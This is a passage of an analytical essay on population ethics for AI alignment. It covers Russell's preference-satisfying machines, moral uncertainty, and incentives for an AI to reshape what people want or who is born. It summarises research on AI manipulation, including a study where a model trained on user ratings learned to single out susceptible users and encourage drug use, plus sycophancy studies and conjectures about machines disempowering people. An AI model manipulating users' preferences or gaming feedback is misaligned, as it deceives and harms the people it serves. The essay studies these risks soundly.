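Strictly, the prevailing theory is a critical-level view, and the total view is one example. Giving 40 per cent probability to the total view and 10 per cent to a neutral level of 5 has the same effect as giving 50 per cent to a neutral level of 1. If the welfare of the future people in question would be below this combined level, the machine would instead aim to prevent their existence, and other theories would again have little influence.

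This result depends on how the theories' values are put on a common scale. The figures above assume that both theories place the same value on a benefit to someone already alive. Another method rescales each theory's values so that equally probable theories have equal influence. Greaves and Ord found that the total view then dominates only under some versions of this method, and they leave open whether it would dominate in practice. They also leave out incomplete and cyclic rankings, so the kind of machine Eckersley proposes could not use their method without further assumptions.

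A more basic objection is that the method brings back a result many people wanted to avoid. If a machine gives the total view any probability, then for any population of excellent lives, some enormous population with lives barely above the combined neutral level will rank higher. This is hardly different from the Repugnant Conclusion if most of the probability assigned to critical-level views goes to the total view.

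Greaves and Ord compare this with a case known as Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use secret powers to give you any amount of happiness in return. You are almost sure this is a lie, but if the promised reward is large enough, handing over the wallet has the higher expected value, which seems absurd. They accept that this objection counts against conclusions about unlimited populations. They think reducing extinction risk is more like buying home insurance, which is worthwhile even though the house will probably never burn down. Their reason is that no honest inquirer should have a credence in the total view of less than about 1 per cent.

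The comparison with insurance is persuasive for small sacrifices but less so for a machine that could impose large ones. At 100 million to one, almost any burden on people now alive would pass the test, and the decision would depend on a small probability that a designer had entered. Greaves and Ord do not think it unreasonable to reject the whole method on such grounds, but anyone who does needs another way to decide under moral uncertainty.

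### Settling the theory first

Russell would rather have people settle the theory before they hand such decisions to machines. To settle it, they would have to agree on which plausible condition to give up, since the theorems show that no ranking satisfies them all.

Greaves and Ord favour more research, but point out that many decisions must be made before it is finished, and that inaction is also a choice. If a couple ask an assistant whether to have a third child and it advises them to wait until philosophers agree, it has in effect advised them against having the child.

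Russell's machine can also defer to people. In the off-switch example, the robot gained by waiting because its owner knew whether the action was good, but the owner may not know this when the action affects who will exist. Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10, and the robot acts only if its owner, Harriet, approves. Deferring is worth 5 on average if she always judges correctly, 1 if she is right 60 per cent of the time, and nothing if she is guessing. People may still have a right to make such decisions themselves, but that reason for deferring does not come from the robot's uncertainty about what they want.

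Eckersley sees a different benefit in uncertainty. He conjectures that powerful machines certain of an open-ended objective will almost always try to disempower others, while machines unsure of their objectives will try to disempower only those who probably threaten a wide range of goals. He has no proof of either claim. The second seems doubtful for a machine that adds up the values different theories assign, weighted by probability, because if one theory dominates the sum, the machine will act much as if it were certain of that theory.

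Keeping options open is more promising, because people may understand these questions better later. They could still decide then to have fewer children, whereas extinction would be irreversible. Even so, the policy is not neutral, because on an antifrustrationist view each further generation adds to the world's losses, and on a strict person-affecting view people now alive would be making sacrifices for a future whose existence benefits nobody.

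How much a delay loses depends on what happens in the meantime. If a plan to expand into space starts a century late, and humanity would otherwise last a million years, the delay loses at most about 0.01 per cent of the future. On the total view, waiting would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of losing the whole future through a mistake by more than 0.01 percentage points. But if humanity faces a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction each year, and the plan would remove that risk, a century's delay carries almost a 10 per cent chance of extinction, and the expected loss is roughly a thousand times greater. A machine should therefore be much more willing to postpone a plan to enlarge the population than a plan to protect it from an asteroid.

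### Whether a theory must avoid the Repugnant Conclusion

If one condition must go, quality is an obvious candidate, but much of the field has spent decades trying to keep it. Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues (2021), in *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, think this effort has gone too far. The 29 signatories, who include Broome, Greaves and Ord, agree that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. They also agree that we have no reason to doubt that ethics is coherent just because the conclusion follows from many plausible principles, and that other properties of a theory matter and may be decisive.

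The statement does not endorse the Repugnant Conclusion or the total view, and it takes no position on whether avoiding the conclusion is desirable. The signatories agree for different reasons, and some reject reasons that others give. Some distrust our intuitions about huge numbers. Some doubt that "a life worth living" has a clear meaning before we have a ranking of populations, which would also be a problem for a designer trying to find the zero point. Others note that the enormous population may never be possible, so theories that disagree about it could agree on every choice we face.

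Zuber and colleagues also report an argument that the average view has repugnant implications of its own once we include people whom the choice does not affect. Suppose a million people in the past had lives at welfare level −10. Adding 10 people at 100 would leave the average at almost −10, while adding a million people at 0.1 would raise it to about −5. On the average view, it is therefore better to add the million lives barely worth living than the 10 excellent ones.

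Dean Spears, one of the signatories, announced the statement on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is not necessary for population ethics* (2021). Some readers there objected to its form. One agreed with every claim in it but thought philosophers should argue with one another instead of collecting signatures. Another saw a hint of an appeal to authority, since the statement offers few new arguments. Its defenders answered that Parfit's influence had kept the field focused on one line of inquiry for decades, and that repeating good arguments is useful when a field has ignored them. Spears replied that the statement takes a substantive position, and that joint papers are common in the other disciplines that study population.

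These objections concern how philosophers should conduct a debate, and they do not refute the statement's main claim. A designer faces a more serious difficulty, which is that accepting the Repugnant Conclusion does not end the conflict. In *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, Arrhenius (2011) shows that a version of the mere addition paradox still arises if we require only that a theory avoid what he calls the Very Repugnant Conclusion. This is the conclusion that a population of excellent lives can be worse than one with any number of terrible lives, provided that the second population also has enough lives barely worth living. The total view implies this conclusion. Ten people at welfare level 100 have a total of 1,000, but 1,000 people at −100 together with 102,000 people at 1 have a total of 2,000.

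Some philosophers are still looking for a version of the total view without these results. Nebel's *Totalism without Repugnance* gives an example that is harder to dismiss as a failure to imagine large numbers. The total view seems to favour replacing ten billion flourishing people with a much larger number of simple creatures, such as oysters, whose short lives contain only mild pleasures. For a machine that adds up satisfied preferences, the equivalent would be creatures that want very little.

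## The incentive to create or shape people who are easy to satisfy

An AI designed to maximise the total satisfaction of preferences would have an incentive to favour people who want very little. It could do this by changing what existing people want or by influencing who is born.

Both possibilities show up when we write the objective out in full. Let $x(a)$ be everything that happens under plan $a$, $P(a)$ the set of people who will ever live under it, and $\theta_i(a)$ the preferences that person $i$ will have. The machine then maximises

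$$U(a) = \sum_{i \in P(a)} u\big(x(a);\, \theta_i(a)\big)$$

The plan $a$ appears three times on the right-hand side. The machine can raise the total by changing $x(a)$ to suit people, which is what Russell has in mind. It can also change $\theta_i(a)$ so that people like what they get, or change $P(a)$ so that the people who exist are easy to please.

Suppose 100 islanders each have a utility of 4 and want a bridge to the mainland. Building one would raise each of them to 7, for a total of 700. An AI that maximizes total utility would instead make a stream of charming films about island life, because these would make the islanders lose interest in the bridge and love their isolation, raising each to 9, for a total of 900.

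This comparison assumes a common scale for each islander's old and new preferences, but their choices cannot establish one. A designer might create one by giving everybody 0 for the future they rank lowest and 1 for the future they rank highest. That makes the problem worse, because anyone whose favourite future takes no effort to arrange scores 1 immediately.

### Changing what people want

In *Human Compatible*, Russell discusses a related form of cheating. He argues that if people train a machine by rewarding it, a capable enough machine will work out how to control them and force them to give it the maximum reward. His remedy is to have the machine treat rewards as evidence of what people want, not as the thing to maximise. Robbie then gains nothing by seizing Harriet's hand and pressing the "approve" button with it, since he would only lose information. But this remedy doesn't remove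 the reason to make the films, because the islanders really do come to love their isolation, and their approval is accurate evidence of their new preferences.

The two-player assistance game avoids the problem by assuming that Harriet's preferences never change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. Russell is one of the co-authors. In their model, $\theta_t$ is a person's "cognitive state" at time $t$, which includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. The machine's action affects both the world and the person, according to the probabilities

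$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

Each cognitive state has its own reward function, so the same event can be good according to a person's old preferences and bad according to their new ones. If no policy is best under all the reward functions a person might come to have, the designer must decide which to use.

An objective that scores each moment by the person's preferences at that moment can reward a machine for changing those preferences, even though the person living through a moment seems the right one to judge it. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, whom a machine can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy videos. Bob rates the first video at −100. Once converted, he rates each further video at +100. The total over three steps is +100, so the machine converts him. Carroll and colleagues think that recommender systems trained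 to maximise clicks over time have roughly this objective.

Using later preferences, on the theory that people judge best in hindsight, is worse still. The machine can now ignore Bob's initial objection, so it converts him even if it plans only one step ahead. Language models are usually trained in a similar way. People rate a response after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

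A machine that follows Bob's earlier preferences protects him if he starts out sceptical, but if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, it keeps him that way and pulls him back whenever he begins to doubt. Such a machine can also change people. In an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. A machine that follows his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there even though he is miserable.

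Carroll and colleagues consider five more rules, including two of their own.

| Preferences that judge the outcome | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Those the person would have had without the machine | The machine gets no credit for helping people improve on them, and it still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Current ones, but the machine must leave their development unchanged | In most of the examples, the machine can only do nothing |
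| Current ones, looking one step ahead | The machine shows clickbait, which wins a click now and loses trust later |
| A single set that the designer considers correct | The designer has to choose the set, and the machine may still lead the person away from it |
| Every set the person could come to have, each of which must rate the plan at least as good as inaction | Often only inaction passes |

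The last rule, ParetoUD, is the safest for Bob, but a single dissenting set of preferences can block a plan. If a designer extended the rule to every preference that future people might have, hardly any large plan would pass.

Good and bad influence can look the same mathematically. Carroll and colleagues note that a different story could make the influence in Bob's example seem desirable. For example, a boy might hate his first reading lessons and then love books for the rest of his life. A designer who wants a machine to teach the boy but leave Bob alone needs a reason from outside the mathematics to treat the two cases differently.

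Long-term planning strengthens the incentive. Carroll and colleagues prove a result for a simple case with two sets of preferences and an irreversible change from one to the other. When people with the new preferences can score higher on average in the long run, a machine that judges each moment by people's preferences at that moment will always make the change if it plans far enough ahead. For example, a change might lower the score by 100 once and then raise it by 1 every year. Without discounting, the gains make up for the loss after a century. With a discount factor of 0.97, an extra 1 a year forever is worth only about 33, so the machine would leave people as they are, but only because it gives later people almost no weight.

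### Evidence from today's assistants

Training can produce the behaviour described in these invented examples. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The model learned to encourage drug use and violence when users rewarded it for doing so. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, it learned to identify them and behaved normally with everyone else. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows what a model can learn from such feedback, but not how many real people would give it.

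Real users sometimes reward harmful influence. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk received more approval than average. Training a model on these ratings could make such conversations more common.

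Experiments have produced mixed results on whether people prefer flattery. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people discuss a personal matter with three assistants, one that agreed with them, one that was neutral and one that challenged them. About 55 per cent most wanted to continue with the one that agreed, mainly because it was easy to talk to and made them feel understood. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people likewise rated themselves 13 per cent more likely to use a sycophantic model again. But in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found no preference for greater sycophancy among 1,500 people facing 30 kinds of decision. Advice from a sycophantic assistant even made their decisions less polarised, because the useful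 information in it generally outweighed the flattery. The subject matter may explain the difference, since people with a personal problem often want sympathy as much as advice.

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week study of 1,364 people, which comes closer to measuring a change in what people want. Participants usually preferred to take their problems to friends and family rather than to an AI, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker, on a seven-point scale, among those who used the sycophantic assistant than among those who used the neutral one. Users of the sycophantic assistant were also slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions (5.51 against 5.70), although they spent just as much time with other people. If these small effects lasted and grew, the assistant would be making its users easier for it to satisfy, while their friends would find it harder to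 satisfy them.

An assistant can also hold preferences in place without any incentive to do so. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a user whose values $V$ move towards the assistant's picture of them, $M$, and towards the values that best suit current conditions, $E$. If we leave out random changes and the influence of other people, their equations are

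$$V_{t+1} = V_t + \alpha(M_t - V_t) + w(E_t - V_t), \qquad M_{t+1} = M_t + \lambda(V_t - M_t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the strength of the assistant's influence, $w$ is how quickly the user learns from experience, and $\lambda$ is how quickly the assistant updates its picture. If conditions change by a steady amount $v$ at each step, the user's values end up trailing behind them by

$$\frac{v}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

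With $v$ at 0.01 and $w$ at 0.1, the gap is 0.1 without an assistant. An assistant with $\alpha$ at 0.2 and $\lambda$ at 0.05 widens it to 0.5. The user may not notice, because people in the model rely on an assistant that matches their values even when those values no longer suit their circumstances. The result comes from equations rather than measurements of real users, but it shows how an assistant that faithfully serves people's past preferences could slow moral change.

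### Changing who exists

Changing adults' preferences takes effort, but new generations eventually replace old ones. An AI that influences births could wait for people who are easier to satisfy instead of changing the preferences of those already alive.

Suppose a machine that maximizes total utility has 100 units of resources and can create one of two populations. The first is ten people who each need 10 units to reach a utility of 10, for a total of 100. The second is a hundred people who each need 1 unit to reach a utility of 5, for a total of 500. The machine chooses the second population because its total is higher, although each person in it is half as satisfied.

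Unlike the people in the Repugnant Conclusion, these hundred are fairly content, and their total utility is higher because each of them needs so few resources. If a type of person needs $r$ units of resources to reach a utility of $u$, then $R$ units produce a total utility of $Ru/r$. A machine that maximises this total and can choose the population will spend all its resources on the type with the highest $u/r$.

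An AI could create people who are easy to satisfy without designing babies. If it planned housing, it could approve tiny flats instead of family homes, so that people who are happy with little space find it easier to have children than people who want more. Since children get many of their preferences from their families, the next generation would probably want less space.

Taking resources from existing people would also increase the sum. Taking 10 units of resources from one of the original ten people loses 10 units of utility, but those resources could support ten newcomers at 5 units of utility each, for a gain of 50. A rule against harming existing people would prevent this, but not a gradual change in who is born.

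Similar selection can happen today without any births. If 60 users rate a service 9 and 40 rate it 4, the average is 7. If the 40 dissatisfied users leave, the average rises to 9, although the service has not improved for anyone. A developer who judges an assistant by the average rating of its current users could reward it for driving dissatisfied users away.

### Utility monsters and digital minds

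The philosopher Robert Nozick made a similar point in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) by imagining a "utility monster", an individual who gains far more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. Utilitarianism then seems to require everyone else to sacrifice themselves for the monster. Parfit found it hard to imagine a life millions of times as worth living as ours, but pointed out that a large enough population could have the same effect.

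Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that artificial minds could turn this thought experiment into a practical problem. They call a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being a "super-beneficiary", and they describe nine ways a digital mind might become one. For example, software is easy to copy, and a digital mind might think thousands of times faster than a person, so that it experiences thousands of years of life in one calendar year. It might also need less energy than a person. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life.

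A designer could give a mind preferences that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist. On the view that a satisfied preference is good in itself, each copy of this mind adds to the total value for little more than the cost of running it.

The other way is to give a mind superhumanly strong preferences, though this is hard to define without a common unit of utility. Shulman and Bostrom note that some methods for giving everyone's preferences equal influence would mostly rule out such minds, but might also give a digital thermostat as much influence as a person. These methods also wouldn't help with the mind that wants fourteen stars, because it gets its favourite future at once whatever scale is used.

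*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Shulman and Bostrom seem to confuse a single being that outweighs a human with many beings that do so together. The difference matters to a designer because limiting how much any one individual can add to the sum would stop Nozick's utility monster from dominating it, but not a trillion minds that each add a modest amount.

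Shulman and Bostrom suggest that humans might keep 0.01 per cent of all resources and leave the rest to digital minds. On the total view, this would be about 99.99 per cent as good as leaving humans with nothing. It might also be at least 90 per cent as good for humans as keeping everything, because digital minds could make the world vastly richer. A machine that maximised the sum would still reject this compromise, because leaving humans with nothing would produce a slightly larger total. The human share would therefore need a separate rule, and Shulman and Bostrom think the greater challenge is keeping such an arrangement in force once digital minds greatly outnumber us.

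### Minds that enjoy serving

One way to protect the human share would be to create digital minds that want to protect it. Philosophers were already debating whether we may create minds that enjoy serving us. Steve Petersen defends the practice in *The Ethics of Robot Servitude* (2007) and *Designing People to Serve* (2012). Suppose an engineer builds a robot that has the moral standing of a person and wants most of all to do laundry. Petersen argues that the robot can have a fulfilling life, that the engineer has not overridden its wishes because it had none before it was built, and that humans do not choose their most basic desires either.

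In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020), Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza object to building a conscious space probe that is eager to die by flying into the Sun to collect data. They think building it is wrong, even though it would go gladly, because it does not value its own life as it should. They hold that an AI with humanlike moral standing should have proper self-respect and be free to explore its values and perhaps change them.

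Petersen's defence has the same weakness as other appeals to non-identity. The engineer had a reason to build a different robot with a richer life if that would have been as easy, just as Clare had a reason to wait.

Shulman and Bostrom say that designing a digital mind differs from genetically engineering an obedient child in two ways. A programmer has to give the mind some preferences, whereas parents can leave a child's genes alone. The child may also have deeper wishes that conflict with obedience, while a digital mind might not. Both points are reasonable, but by the same reasoning it would be permissible to create the space probe, as long as its designers removed all its doubts.

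A preference-based objective gives a machine no reason to reject the probe either, since both the probe and the scientists get what they want. Schwitzgebel and Garza's objection concerns which preferences a mind ought to have, but the machine's objective measures only whether preferences are satisfied.

### What the restriction to humans leaves open

Russell's first principle counts only human preferences, so the laundry robot and the mind that wants fourteen stars would add nothing of their own to the total. His machine would have no reason to fill data centres with contented software unless people wanted it to. The machine's programming would not add new preferences either. In *Human Compatible*, Russell explains that a robot in a vegetarian household learns not to cook meat there but does not become a vegetarian, because its only preference is to help people.

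The restriction does not remove the incentive to favour humans who are easy to satisfy. Both populations in the example with 100 units of resources were human, and so were the islanders who lost interest in their bridge.

The incentive also depends on who counts as human. Suppose a computer could run an exact simulation of Harriet's brain, with her memories, habits and wishes. If the simulation counts, the machine could easily make a million copies of her. If it does not, Harriet's preferences would lose all their weight when she moved from her body to a computer, although she would still want the same things. Shulman and Bostrom discuss a principle that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. They also note that an exact copy may not be a new person. A designer could therefore count all identical copies as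 one, but small differences between them would soon make this rule hard to apply.

AI systems, like unborn people, could gain weight in the objective because people care about them, and a machine could increase that weight by making people fonder of an AI companion.

If some AI systems have preferences that matter morally, excluding them would be a serious wrong. Shulman and Bostrom note that people have used similar privileges to justify oppressing other humans and abusing animals. Whether any existing AI system has such preferences is unsettled, partly because people disagree about what having them would require.

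On one common view, a system has a preference if attributing one helps explain its behaviour. Some evidence suggests that language models meet this standard. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) had models choose between many pairs of outcomes and found that more capable models made more consistent choices, which fitted a utility function better. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, Claude Opus 4 consistently avoided harmful tasks when it had a choice. But training shapes such choices, and researchers have found that a model's stated values can change with the wording or format of a question.

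Many philosophers think that preferences matter morally only if the being that has them is conscious. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2023) checked AI systems for properties that leading scientific theories associate with consciousness. It found no strong candidates, but also no obvious technical barrier to building one. The systems it checked were far weaker than today's. Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers for a 2025 paper. The median respondent gave a 1 per cent chance that AI systems with subjective experience existed by 2024 and a 25 per cent chance that they would exist by 2034. These answers are opinions, since there is no agreed test for subjective experience in AI.

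Even a low probability could matter a lot if a machine multiplied it by the number of minds. At 1 per cent, 800 billion digital minds would count for as much as the eight billion people now alive. A company could then gain influence over the machine by running more copies of its software.

### Safeguards and what they cost

A designer could count only people who will exist whatever the machine does. The machine would then have no reason to choose the hundred easily satisfied people over the ten, because neither group would count. But this kind of rule led to the draining of the valley's groundwater, and it would also allow the machine to create people whose lives were terrible.

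The rule also stops working once somebody else has created the new minds. Suppose a company starts running 100 digital minds, each of which gets 5 units of utility from a unit of resources, while humans get only 1. The digital minds now exist whatever the machine does, so if it has 100 units of resources to distribute, it gives them all to the digital minds, for a total utility of 500 instead of 100. A machine that predicted this might try to stop the company to protect the humans who would lose out, but a machine that started work a day after the minds were created would favor them. Shulman and Bostrom add that an existing digital mind could gain far more life by running faster. The rule would count this benefit in full because that mind already exists.

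A high neutral level would reduce the incentive to create many moderately satisfied people. If the machine subtracts *c* from each person's utility, the ten people score 10(10 − *c*) and the hundred score 100(5 − *c*), so the ten score higher when *c* is above about 4.4. However, if each of the hundred could reach a utility of 10 with a single unit of resources, the hundred would score higher at every neutral level below 10. A high neutral level therefore doesn't remove the incentive to create the minds that are easiest to satisfy fully. It would also count many decent human lives as losses.

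A third option is to give the machine no credit for satisfaction that it has engineered. It could judge the islanders' lives by the preferences they would have had without its influence, so the films would add nothing to its score and the bridge would score higher. But it would also get no credit for teaching the boy to love books. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think that influence on preferences is unavoidable and often good, and they would limit it instead of forbidding it. One of their limits is that people must not regret the changes too much, judged by their final preferences. The films would easily pass this test, because by then the islanders love their isolation. Other limits, on how far a machine may move people's preferences, would have to provide most of the protection.

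The rule cannot apply to people who exist only because of the machine, since there are no preferences they would have had without it. After a few generations, that could be nearly everyone. A designer could instead have the machine judge everyone by typical human preferences. If a typical person gets 1 unit of utility from each unit of resources, the hundred people with modest needs would score 1 each, for a total of 100. The ten people would also total 100, so the machine would have no reason to choose the hundred. But it would treat a contented monk as badly deprived and might press luxuries on him that he does not want.

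It would also be hard to tell which satisfaction the machine had engineered. Williams and colleagues tried using other language models to remove manipulative conversations from the training data. This helped in some cases, but in others the model learned subtler forms of manipulation.

Finally, a designer could leave decisions about creating people and digital minds to humans. A machine could still estimate how a housing plan would affect births, but it would not treat a larger or more easily satisfied population as a reason to favor the plan. This would block the machine's most direct ways of choosing who exists, and it fits Russell's hope that machines will defer to us. But people may decide badly. Companies could profit from creating cheap digital workers, and parents might want obedient children.

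Governments could limit what people may create. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that if humans could have a baby every few minutes, societies would probably require permits, or a deposit to cover each child's needs. Someone who could copy themselves might have to share one vote with all the copies. Similar rules for digital minds could stop a company from creating enough voters to decide an election, but if those minds were persons, the rules would also restrict their freedom to reproduce.

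Human control also gives less protection if the machine can influence the people in charge. Suppose a town votes on whether to build tiny flats or family homes, and the machine's score depends on how satisfied the residents are afterwards. The machine then has an incentive to persuade residents before the vote that they don't need much space.

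## Leaving the question to people's considered moral views

A machine that left decisions about creating people to humans would still have to learn what those humans want, ideally before it had persuaded them of anything. Many people have views on the subject that concern more than their own comfort. They may think that human extinction would be a tragedy, or that it is wrong to have a child who will suffer. Russell's notion of preference covers anything a person cares about, so his machine should learn these moral views too. Perhaps it could then use our population axiology instead of needing its own.

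### Moral views as preferences

Russell comes close to this proposal in note 28 to his ninth chapter. He points out that people may care about how well-being is distributed as well as how much there is. Some would accept a smaller total to avoid severe inequality, while others would prefer that nobody had preferences about inequality at all. He concludes that his approach accommodates people's different moral theories without insisting that any of them is correct, and he credits Toby Ord with pointing this out. He doesn't mention population size in the note, but the same reasoning would cover a neighbour who holds the total view and another who holds the average view.

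Suppose person *i* has well-being $w_i$ and ranks populations by a value function $V_i$, which matters to them with strength $m_i$. If the machine adds up the utilities of living people, it maximises

$$\sum_i w_i(a) + \sum_i m_i V_i(a)$$

The second sum acts as the machine's population axiology, although nobody chose it. It has the same form as Greaves and Ord's sum over moral theories, but it weights each theory by how many people hold it and how strongly, not by how likely it is to be true.

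It can also go wrong in the same way. Suppose 990 of 1,000 living people hold the average view, and each loses 1 unit of utility for every unit that average welfare falls. The other ten hold the total view, and each gains 0.001 for every unit added to total welfare. A plan would replace a future of 1,000 people at 10 with a future of *N* people at 5. Leaving aside effects on their own well-being, the 990 lose 4,950 in total and the ten gain 0.05*N* − 100 in total. Once *N* passes 101,000, the ten gain more than the 990 lose.

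A designer could prevent this by letting nobody's utility vary by more than 1. The ten could then add at most 10 to the sum, however large the population. But if someone sincerely thinks a trillion good lives are a thousand times better than a billion, the sum would no longer reflect the full size of that difference. The designer's choice of scale would determine much of what the proposal was supposed to leave to people's own views.

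Russell adds that no moral theory should have much sway over outcomes for people who hold a different one. Gardels, in *Human-Compatible AI*, quotes him arguing similarly that if a machine maximises the sum of everyone's utilities, an action that affects only Chinese people will reflect their values, and one that affects only Americans will reflect theirs. If an action affects both groups and their preferences conflict, somebody has to make trade-offs, whether a machine, the United Nations or a company.

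This is a sensible form of toleration among people who already exist, but it is hard to apply to views about population, because those views are mostly about other people's lives. Whether a couple have a third child matters most to the child, who does not hold a moral theory yet. If Russell's limit protects people who will hold a theory later, it leaves the living with little say over the future, and the machine can easily comply by favouring the birth of people who will agree with the majority. If the limit protects only people who hold a theory now, it does nothing for the child.

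### What people say about population

Adding up people's moral views would be easier if most people agreed. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, studied those views in nine online studies in the United States. Their abstract gives 5,776 participants, but the separate studies recruited 4,776 in total, of whom 4,191 passed the checks on attention and understanding.

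Three of the studies asked what share of a world's people would have to be happy for it to be better that the world existed than not. When the happy people felt as if they were falling in love and the unhappy people felt as if they were being tortured, the average answer was about 76 per cent. Torture may be more intense than love, so another study described both feelings as mild and equal in strength. The average then fell to 62 per cent, and the most common answer was 51 per cent.

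In two studies, participants rated how adding one person would change a world, on a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 meaning no difference. Adding an extremely happy person to a million people with neutral lives scored 5.06, and adding an extremely unhappy one scored 3.08. The gain was about as large as the loss, which conflicts with both Narveson's slogan and the procreation asymmetry. The pattern was the same whether the world began empty or with ten billion people. Caviola and colleagues also describe an earlier survey by Spears about a couple deciding whether to have another child. Nearly 75 per cent of respondents thought the child's future happiness and suffering were both morally relevant, and only 15 per cent thought suffering alone was.

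The other four studies compared whole civilisations. In three of them, participants had to accept that neither civilisation would run short of resources or become overpopulated. When everyone was equally happy, they preferred 10,000 people to 1,000, but they preferred one billion to ten billion. Some comments suggest they still worried about crowding. They also preferred 4,000 people with a happiness of 60 to 6,000 people with a happiness of 40, on a scale from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) through 0 (neutral) to 100 (the best bliss imaginable). The two civilisations have the same total happiness, but only 47 per cent of participants recognised this.

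In the last two studies, Caviola and colleagues told some participants to follow their gut reaction and others to think long and hard. The table gives the average scores for happy civilisations, from 1 (strongest preference for the smaller civilisation) to 7 (strongest preference for the larger one).

| Smaller civilisation | Larger civilisation | Gut reaction | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people at 100 | 100,000 at 90 | 4.79 | 5.04 |
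| 1,000 people at 100 | 100,000 at 70 | 3.51 | 4.21 |
| 1,000 people at 100 | 100,000 at 50 | 2.71 | 3.28 |
| 1,000 people at 100 | 1 billion at 50 | 2.91 | 3.55 |
| 1,000 people at 100 | the same 1,000, plus 1,000 at 90 | 4.17 | 4.48 |
| 1,000 people at 100 | the same 1,000, plus 1,000 at 50 | 3.11 | 3.86 |
| 1,000 people at 100 | the same 1,000, plus 1,000 at 10 | 2.71 | 3.39 |

People seem to care about both the average and the total, and reflection moves them towards the total. Caviola and colleagues do not take this as evidence that the total view is more rational. They suggest that the average may have been easier to see in these examples, and that people might lean the other way if the total were easier.

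The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public reviews of research, had two experts evaluate the paper. In *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*, Reinstein calls the paper a strong start that needs follow-up before anyone can be reasonably confident about what people in general think. One of the experts, Stijn Bruers, had only weak confidence in the finding that people reject the procreation asymmetry. According to the Unjournal evaluation, he expects people's answers to depend on which populations they are choosing between. He thinks more people might accept the asymmetry if it helped them avoid a repugnant conclusion.

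### What a machine would infer

A machine could use the last three rows of the table to estimate people's neutral level. If scores rise in a straight line between the levels tested, they reach the midpoint of 4 when the extra people are at about 84 for gut reactions and about 59 for reflective answers. But when the same participants were asked in general terms whether it is good for new happy people to exist even if they are less happy than the current average, they tended to say yes, with an average score of 4.85. That suggests a much lower neutral level, perhaps close to zero. About 27 per cent of the participants followed the total view on the general question and the average view on the concrete ones.

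Suppose a housing plan would lead to a million extra people with a welfare level of 70. The machine would count them as a loss if it had asked people for gut reactions, as a modest gain if it had asked them to reflect, and as a large gain if it had asked only the general question.

Answers also change when people imagine bringing a world about instead of judging it. *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, from an advocacy group called the Center for Reducing Suffering, cites related work by Caviola and colleagues in which people wanted roughly 100 happy people for each unhappy one before they would push a button to create a new world. A world where 90 per cent of people are happy has nine for each unhappy one, far below that ratio, yet most people in the main studies would probably have thought it better that such a world exist. Caviola and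 colleagues found a difference in the same direction in preliminary studies, but warn that the wording of the questions could explain part of it. Russell's machine both compares futures and helps bring them about, so it would have to decide which kind of answer to follow.

Some answers look like mistakes. Participants tended to prefer a civilisation with 1,000 people at −100 and another 1,000 at −90 to one with only the 1,000 at −100. The larger civilisation has a slightly better average but nearly twice as much suffering. Russell does not want machines to assume that people want whatever their choices lead to. When the Go champion Lee Sedol played a move that guaranteed his defeat by the program AlphaGo, he wanted to win but could not work out all the consequences of his move.

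Russell also describes an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman in which people held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water was one degree warmer. Most chose to repeat the longer trial, although it contained all the pain of the shorter one and more. As with the miserable civilisations, adding slightly milder misery made the whole seem better. This fits one of the explanations Caviola and colleagues propose, that people judge a population as if it were a single life.

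A machine could therefore treat the preference for the larger miserable civilisation as an error, and nearly all philosophers would agree, but it would have much less support for treating other answers that way. The rules of Go define winning, so Lee Sedol's move was clearly a mistake. There is no agreed aim by which to judge someone mistaken for preferring 1,000 people at 100 to the same 1,000 plus another 1,000 at 10. If the machine classed that preference as an error too, it would be overriding the views it was meant to learn in favour of the total view.

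People may also have no settled preference for the machine to find. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct their preferences from their reasons and values. This seems especially likely for a question that most people have never considered. Different wordings of the question might then lead someone to construct different preferences.

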